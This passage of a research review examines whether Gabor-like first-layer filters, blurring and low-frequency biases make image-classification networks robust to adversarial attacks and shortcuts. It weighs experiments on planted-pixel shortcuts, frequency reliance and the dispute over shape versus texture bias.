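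Some of the robustness these filters seem to give may not be real. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes the same one-weight filters in another MNIST network, which resisted gradient-based attacks but did poorly against attacks that use only the network's decisions. A threshold has a gradient of zero wherever its output is zero, so PGD can miss useful attack directions.

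Attempts to build such filters by hand have had mixed results. Mądry and colleagues gave a network thresholds and other features they had seen in their robust network, but trained it without attacks, and PGD fooled it on every test image. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that replacing the first layer with two fixed thresholding channels improved robustness at each training budget. On MNIST, the right filters can apparently help adversarial training but do not work well without it.

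The pattern extends beyond black-and-white digits. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), almost all the robust networks had many first-layer filters that only add up the colour channels at one pixel. The researchers did not examine the larger first-layer filters of networks trained on ImageNet, but they expected the same pattern there. Chen and colleagues' pictures show smooth edge detectors, which suggests otherwise.

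Gavrikov and Keuper found that robust networks have more varied filters overall, whereas Chen and colleagues found less variety in the first layer. These findings can both be right, because the first layer has only a tiny share of a network's filters and Gavrikov and Keuper found that it changes differently from the rest.

The norm used in training may explain part of the difference between smooth and single-pixel filters. Suppose one filter reads a single pixel and another averages nine. In a smooth region of an image, their responses are about equal. With an $L_\infty$ budget of $e$, an attacker can change either response by $e$, because it can shift all nine pixels by $e$ at once. With an $L_2$ budget of $e$, it can change the single pixel by $e$ but the average by only $e/3$. Training against $L_2$ attacks therefore gives the network a reason to average neighbouring pixels that training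 against $L_\infty$ attacks doesn't. Chen and colleagues trained against $L_2$ attacks, while the networks with single-pixel filters trained against $L_\infty$ attacks. The images also differed, so the norm is only one possible cause.

### A jagged filter in failed training

Another apparent counterexample comes from fast adversarial training, which saves computation by replacing PGD's many steps with a single step that uses the whole budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss had become so uneven around each image that the gradient there no longer pointed towards the most damaging perturbation.

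The same failure occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where the cause was easier to find. One filter had become a Laplace filter, a two-dimensional analogue of $[-1,2,-1]$ that is very sensitive to fine noise. This network was not robust even after adversarial training, so its jagged filter is consistent with the link between smoothness and robustness. If anything, it supports the link, at least in a very small network.

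One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, trained on a single-step attack, classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack, compared with 90.3% of clean images and 0.0% under PGD. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) suggests that such networks do better on attacked images than on clean ones because they learn to read the label from the perturbation, which the attack computes using the correct label. Different first-layer channels respond to different types of examples, so part of the first layer detects the attack rather than the object.

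### Building Gabor filters into a network

Comparing trained networks cannot show whether first-layer filters cause robustness, because adversarial training changes the later layers too. In Chen and colleagues' networks, about 10% to 15% of the units in the tested layers switched from detecting higher-level features, such as objects, to colours and textures. Pérez and colleagues tested the filters more directly by forcing the early ones to be Gabor functions and training the networks normally.

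In their Gabor layer, training adjusts the envelope, aspect ratio, frequency and phase of a few Gabor functions. The layer applies each function at eight fixed rotations, each with its own trainable scale. Unlike a VOneBlock, it has no noise or complex cells.

They also worked out a limit on how much such a filter can amplify a perturbation. A layer $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $K$ if $\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le K\|x-x'\|$ for every pair of images, so that a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of $e$ changes the output by at most $Ke$. For a convolution, the smallest possible $K$ is the peak of the filter's Fourier transform, which cannot exceed the sum of its absolute weights. Since a cosine never exceeds 1 in size, that sum cannot exceed the sum of the envelope's values. The envelope equals 1 at the centre, and replacing its other values along each axis with the largest of them gives

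$$K\le\left(1+N_u\,e^{-\sigma^2a^2}\right)\left(1+N_v\,e^{-\sigma^2\gamma^2b^2}\right)$$

$N_u$ and $N_v$ are the numbers of off-centre grid positions along the two axes, and $a$ and $b$ are the distances from the centre to the nearest of these positions. In this version of the Gabor function, $\sigma$ multiplies distance, so a larger $\sigma$ means a narrower envelope.

The frequency and phase drop out of the calculation with the cosine, so the bound is the same for coarse and fine stripes. The bound falls towards 1 as $\sigma$ grows and the filter shrinks to a single-pixel spike. Pérez and colleagues used this to design a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that rewards large values of $\sigma$. The regulariser limits a filter's gain but doesn't make the filter smoother. It also doesn't constrain the trainable scales, which could increase during training and restore the gain.

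They tested the networks with $L_\infty$ attacks of 200 PGD steps and ten random restarts per image. The table shows some of their results as percentage accuracy under attack. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Network and images | Budget | Standard | Gabor layers | Gabor layers and regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.2 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 22.7 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 2/255 | 40.3 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
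| WideResNet, SVHN | 8/255 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 30.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 26.6 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 8/255 | 3.0 | 2.2 | not tested |

Gabor layers helped in most of the tests on small images, with little loss of clean accuracy. The gain did not always come from the first layer alone. In VGG16 on CIFAR-100, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 18.5% to 20.1%, and the rest of the improvement came from replacing the second and third layers as well. The number of Gabor functions also mattered. LeNet with two of them had 80.6% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.1, about the same as the standard network's 80.0%, but with three it had only 63.0%.

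The regulariser helped most on MNIST, where it turned every first-layer filter into a single-pixel spike. These spikes are essentially the thresholding filters that adversarial training produces on the same images, so this result suggests that limiting a filter's gain matters more than giving it stripes. In AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the regulariser had almost no effect on the filters or the accuracy.

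Some of the accuracy figures are too high to trust. The undefended standard VGG16 kept 23.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, whereas Mądry and colleagues' undefended networks kept 0.8% and 3.5% under a PGD attack with only 20 steps. On ImageNet, the standard VGG16 was even slightly more accurate at 16/255 (3.3%) than at 8/255 (3.0%). Worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the perturbation budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. PGD must have missed some damaging perturbations, and Gabor layers may have improved the scores partly by making the gradients harder for the attack to follow.

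When Pérez and colleagues combined Gabor layers and the regulariser with adversarial training, accuracy for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 rose only from 42.0% to 44.0%. This comparison is probably more trustworthy, since adversarial training usually leaves gradients that PGD can follow. On ImageNet, Gabor layers did not improve accuracy under attack, although the researchers had adapted an already trained network instead of training one from scratch.

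### Matching VOneNet without a V1 model

A network can also gain as much robustness as a VOneNet without any built-in Gabor filters. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) compared VOneAlexNet with LowpassAlexNet, a version of AlexNet they modified to reduce aliasing. Aliasing happens when a network shrinks a map by keeping only some of its values, and stripes too fine for the smaller map reappear as false, coarser stripes. LowpassAlexNet reduces this by smoothing its maps before shrinking them.

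The two networks were about equally robust to $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, and both were more robust than plain AlexNet. This agrees with the finding that an EVNet without its VOneBlock was about as robust as a VOneNet. The result also shows that smoothing between layers can protect a network, so studies of where robustness comes from should look beyond the first layer.

Feather and colleagues then tested which differences between images have little effect on the two networks' responses. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's responses at a chosen stage almost matched its responses to a real photograph. The resulting image, called a metamer, is nearly equivalent to the photograph for that network from that stage on. If people are insensitive to the same differences, they should be able to recognise what the metamer shows.

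Twenty participants sorted the metamers into 16 categories, such as cat or bicycle. They recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's, mainly at intermediate stages. At the final stages, neither network's metamers were easy to recognise. So a simple anti-aliasing change made AlexNet's later processing more human-like than the V1 model did, even though the two networks resisted attacks equally well.

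Adversarial training also made metamers more recognisable to people, and the researchers tested whether smoothness could explain this. They generated metamers from a standard AlexNet with a penalty on the total variation of the image. People recognised these more often than metamers made without the penalty, but less often than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not bring the same benefit as adversarial training. The penalty test is indirect because it smooths the images rather than the network's filters, but it suggests that adversarial training does more than remove fine detail.

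### What filter shape can explain

Filter shape affects which perturbations reach the later layers. This can explain why the robust AlexNet tolerates pixel noise and why thresholds work on MNIST. Filter shape alone cannot explain robustness to a white-box attack, because the attacker can choose a perturbation that passes through the filters, and a fixed first layer does not stop the later layers from amplifying it. For example, VOneNet without its noise is still fragile.

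Robust filters may still make the later layers' task much easier. A direct test would be to copy the first layer of an adversarially trained network into a new one, freeze it and train the remaining layers on ordinary images. If the new network kept most of the robustness, the filters would be responsible for much of it. The results with Gabor layers on ImageNet suggest that the new network would keep little.

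## Whether Gabor-like filters keep networks from using shortcuts

A first layer that does little against white-box attacks could still keep a network from using shortcuts. A shortcut is a fixed property of the training data, so filters that remove it will keep working, whereas a white-box attacker can adapt to them.

Networks pick up fine patterns that predict the label but that people ignore. The argument for Gabor filters is that if the first layer can't pass those patterns on, the later layers have to learn something else, ideally the object's shape. This works only if the shortcut is a fine pattern and shape is the best remaining predictor.

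### A class label hidden in one pixel

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, planted shortcuts in CIFAR-10 photographs, so they knew which cue a network could exploit. They enlarged the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and altered them in one of three ways. The first changed a single pixel, whose position and colour depended on the class, with some random variation. The second turned 3% to 6% of the pixels black or white, with a different rate for each class. The third brightened or darkened the whole image by up to 50 grey levels, depending on the class, and added faint noise.

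Two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, were trained on photographs with marks that indicated the class. They were then tested on new photographs with the correct marks, with marks swapped between classes, and with no marks. A network that recognises objects should score about the same on all three tests. Both networks were almost perfect with the correct marks and close to chance without them, except that ResNet-101 scored somewhat above that in the single-pixel version. When the pixels or speckle were swapped, accuracy was at or below chance because the networks chose the class that the mark indicated.

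Training first on unmarked photographs did not stop a network from relying on the pixel. A VGG-16 trained this way reached nearly 90% accuracy, but after further training on photographs with the pixel, it scored 0% when the pixels were swapped. In another test, where only three of the ten classes had the pixel, the network learned the other seven normally but still identified those three by the pixel alone.

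Even when only 90% of the training images had the pixel, the shortcut reduced accuracy on unmarked photographs to about 70%, compared with about 90% for ordinary training. Weight decay, a standard method for discouraging overfitting, made the drop worse.

### What the Gabor filters blocked

The researchers then replaced VGG-16's first layer with 64 fixed Gabor filters, in eight orientations, four phases and two aspect ratios. Unlike a VOneBlock, this layer had no noise and used a single wavelength, which ranged from 3 to 8 pixels across networks. They used greyscale images at the original size of 32 by 32 pixels. Ordinary networks also relied on the marks at that size, so the smaller images don't explain the results.

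When the filters had wavelengths of at least 4 or 5 pixels, the network no longer used the speckle or the single pixel as a shortcut. It scored about the same whether these cues were correct, swapped or missing. The change in brightness still had some effect, though much less than in an ordinary network.

The filters weaken the signal from a lone pixel but don't block it. When a filter slides over one bright pixel, its output is a faint copy of the filter's pattern. A stripe that matches the filter across 20 pixels produces a much stronger response, because the filter adds up 20 such contributions. Filters with longer wavelengths are larger and add up more pixels, which fits the finding that the marks stopped mattering as the wavelength increased.

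The brightness change is the coarsest of the three marks and was the hardest to remove. A perfectly balanced filter would not respond to it, but a Gabor filter with a bright stripe in the middle is only roughly balanced, so it may let some of the signal through.

The filters also lowered accuracy on unmarked photographs from about 95% to about 70%. Malhotra and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the missing colour and the single wavelength, and part to the loss of fine detail that ordinary networks use and people don't. Image size probably matters too. Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels fit about six times across a CIFAR-10 photograph but 45 times across an ImageNet one, so the same filter discards much more of the object in the smaller image. VOneResNet50, which also keeps colour and has a range of wavelengths, lost far less accuracy on ImageNet.

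The researchers accept that a network would still use any predictive feature large enough to pass through the filters, such as a patch of grass behind a cow. Such a feature could also be a coloured patch if the filters receive colour channels, as they do in a VOneBlock.

### Shortcuts in coarse patterns

Some real shortcuts lie in the coarse, low-frequency content of images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which surface pattern matters more than outline, such as classifying tissue slides, fabrics and types of ground. They removed the lowest spatial frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10%, which suggests that those frequencies did not hold the most useful information. On tissue slides, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%.

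Networks trained on the complete images got most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry shading and camera effects. Mild fog, which alters these frequencies, lowered accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing the low frequencies before training and testing improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, where object shape matters more, removing them raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.6%, which is little more than the variation between training runs.

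In tests similar to the cow-on-grass example, the same study trained networks on photographs of animals, plants and other subjects against four types of background, then tested them on another type. Removing the lowest frequencies improved accuracy by 8% in one test and 4% in another, which suggests that the networks had been using coarse background cues.

A V1-like front end would remove only some of these cues. For the fabric images, Şirin and colleagues removed frequencies up to about 8 cycles per image. The VOneBlock's filters are tuned to 4 to 45 cycles per image, so they would weaken the coarsest of these cues and pass the rest. A layer that smooths the image would pass all of these cues and remove the finer detail that the network should use.

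Shortcuts can even make a network look robust. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for small sets of frequencies, about 5% of the total, that were enough for a network to recognise a class. In the most extreme case, a ResNet18 recognised 94% of window screen images from those frequencies alone, but only 66% from the complete images.

Classes with such shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on ImageNet-C and under a single-step attack with a budget of 4/255. They had lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which change or remove the usual textures. The first result is weak evidence that shortcuts help, because these classes were also easier on ordinary photographs and a single-step attack is easy to resist. The result on renditions is stronger evidence that shortcuts affect accuracy, since classes that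 were simply easier to recognize should have kept their advantage there.

### Do low frequencies make networks robust?

Robust networks tend to rely on coarser detail. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, measured this with hybrid images, which combine the coarse detail of one photograph with the fine detail of another from a different class. They adjusted the frequency that divides coarse from fine until a network chose the two classes equally often. A lower dividing frequency means that the network needs less coarse detail to choose the class of the coarse photograph.

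The dividing point was 0.528 of the highest frequency along either axis of the image for an ordinary network, and 0.371 for a network also trained to match activity in mouse V1. The mouse-trained network was also harder to fool. The smallest perturbation that succeeded averaged 3.09/255, compared with 1.34/255 for the ordinary network.

Training another network to match monkey V1 had smaller effects. The dividing point fell from 0.426 to 0.376, and the average smallest perturbation rose from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255. Li and colleagues point out that monkey V1 cells preferred about 16 cycles per image in the images shown to the animals, while mouse V1 cells preferred about 3. A front end that resembles primate V1 therefore does not have to favour low frequencies.

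The researchers also computed the smallest perturbations that made each of 17 CIFAR-10 networks misclassify images. These were mostly fine detail for ordinary networks and coarser for networks trained to resist attacks or corruptions. The networks with the coarsest perturbations generally also required the largest ones.

Adding a fixed blurring layer to a ResNet18 made it more resistant to attacks and common corruptions but lowered its clean accuracy by a few points. Too much blur lowered accuracy on corrupted images again. On ImageNet, adversarially trained networks were biased toward low frequencies but were less accurate on corrupted images than an ordinary network, so this bias alone does not guarantee robustness to corruptions.

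Li and colleagues suggest that a Gabor front end works much like their blurring layer. Blurring can explain only part of VOneNet's robustness, though, because the network became less accurate under attack when Dapello and colleagues removed its high-frequency filters.

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether the frequency preference causes the robustness. They began with networks trained to match activity in different parts of the human visual system. The more robust networks relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (a rank correlation of 0.87) and on those between 28 and 56 (0.98), a band especially important for human object recognition.

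They then tried to produce the same preferences directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled everything outside a chosen frequency band, which made the networks rely more on that band. A preference for low frequencies made the networks slightly more robust at best. A preference for the 28 to 56 band made them less robust, as did training on both bands.

The networks pushed towards low frequencies changed their frequency preferences far more than the brain-matched networks did, but gained little robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that the preference for low frequencies is mainly a by-product of learning more brain-like responses. Their conference abstract, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (2026), describes similar experiments with filtering and added noise, in which neither the low-frequency preference nor the human-channel preference improved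 robustness.

These experiments do less to rule out fixed filters as a defence. Training on scrambled images encourages a network to ignore fine detail, but the network can still respond to it, whereas a fixed blurring layer removes the detail from every image.

### Shape and texture after adversarial training

Chen and colleagues tested which features their standard and adversarially trained networks used. They first showed the networks cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the networks chose one of the two classes, the standard ones chose the shape 25% of the time and the adversarially trained ones 67%.

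They also altered ordinary photographs to remove shape or texture. Each pair of figures in the table gives the standard network's result first and the robust one's second. The first row is the percentage of shape choices, and the other rows are accuracy on altered versions of photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape choices in cue conflicts | 26.4 → 65.3 | 25.1 → 65.6 | 22.2 → 70.4 |
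| Common corruptions | 35.1 → 44.9 | 58.3 → 38.8 | 56.9 → 48.8 |
| Patches shuffled | 34.6 → 16.9 | 49.7 → 31.2 | 58.0 → 34.5 |
| Texture replaced at random | 6.3 → 9.1 | 13.7 → 12.5 | 10.7 → 15.6 |
| Pure black and white | 20.1 → 35.3 | 43.5 → 44.6 | 17.0 → 53.9 |
| Silhouettes | 7.7 → 9.3 | 10.2 → 24.1 | 4.0 → 22.3 |

Shuffling the patches, which destroys the overall shape but keeps much of the texture, hurt the robust networks more than the non-robust ones. The robust networks usually did better than the non-robust ones when the texture was removed. So the shift from texture towards shape also appears outside cue-conflict images.

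Only AlexNet improved on common corruptions, so the networks did not become better at handling damaged images in general. The robust networks recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes, so they were still poor at recognising objects by outline.

### The dispute over texture bias

Cue-conflict images may not separate shape from texture cleanly. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the textures in the standard set contain colours and pieces of outline, and fill the background as well as the object. People taking the original test also chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

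Burgert and colleagues removed one type of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away the texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy and people kept 98%. When they cut the images into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, the network kept 28% and people kept 76%. They conclude that standard networks depend mainly on local shape, such as an object's edges and parts. A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62% in the shuffling test, so this dependence is not built into the architecture.

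Their method has its own problems. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates artificial edges that may interfere with a network's classifications. The researchers also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. The results are good evidence against a simple texture bias, but they don't reliably measure how much each feature matters.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the shape-bias score. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network's shape-bias score can therefore rise just because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

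A new test uses separate shape and texture images to score recognition of each over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It showed no significant change in shape preference in 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s (p = 0.49), whereas the older test showed a clear increase (p = 0.00005). Adversarial training did not improve recognition of either shape or texture.

This result is less independent than it looks, because Kim and colleagues had expected no change and treated the match as evidence that their test works. The disagreement with Chen and colleagues may come partly from the choice of images. Chen and colleagues made their silhouettes and shuffled images from photographs that both networks already classified correctly, which hides the drop in overall accuracy from adversarial training. Adversarial training probably does make networks rely less on texture, but the 67% figure doesn't show that they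 have become good at recognising shape. The higher shape bias of VOneNets and EVNets doesn't show this either.

### Blocking a shortcut is not the same as learning the object

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, tested directly whether V1-like filters help a network use shape. They trained AlexNet on 16 object classes and blurred half of the training images. The network recognised blurred photographs about as reliably as people did, but its shape bias rose only slightly. It was also no better than an ordinary AlexNet at recognising photographs partly covered by grey tiles, which left the object's overall layout visible.

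One possible reason was that AlexNet's first layer lacked the right filters at several scales. When the researchers replaced that layer with a VOneBlock and repeated the training, the results barely changed on any of these tests. Piper and colleagues found a higher shape bias with a VOneBlock in a larger network trained on more classes, but that network still relied mostly on texture.

This fits the planted-pixel experiments. They showed that a network with Gabor filters ignored the pixel, but they did not test whether it had learned to recognise shapes. Malhotra and colleagues say explicitly that the filters do not ensure this. Once the filters remove one cue, training favours whichever remaining cue best predicts the label, which could be fur texture or background colour.

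Changing the training images can have a much larger effect. Chen and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures with randomly replaced textures, so that texture no longer predicted the label. It classified 81% of cue-conflict images by shape. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it classified 80% of the cue-conflict images by texture.
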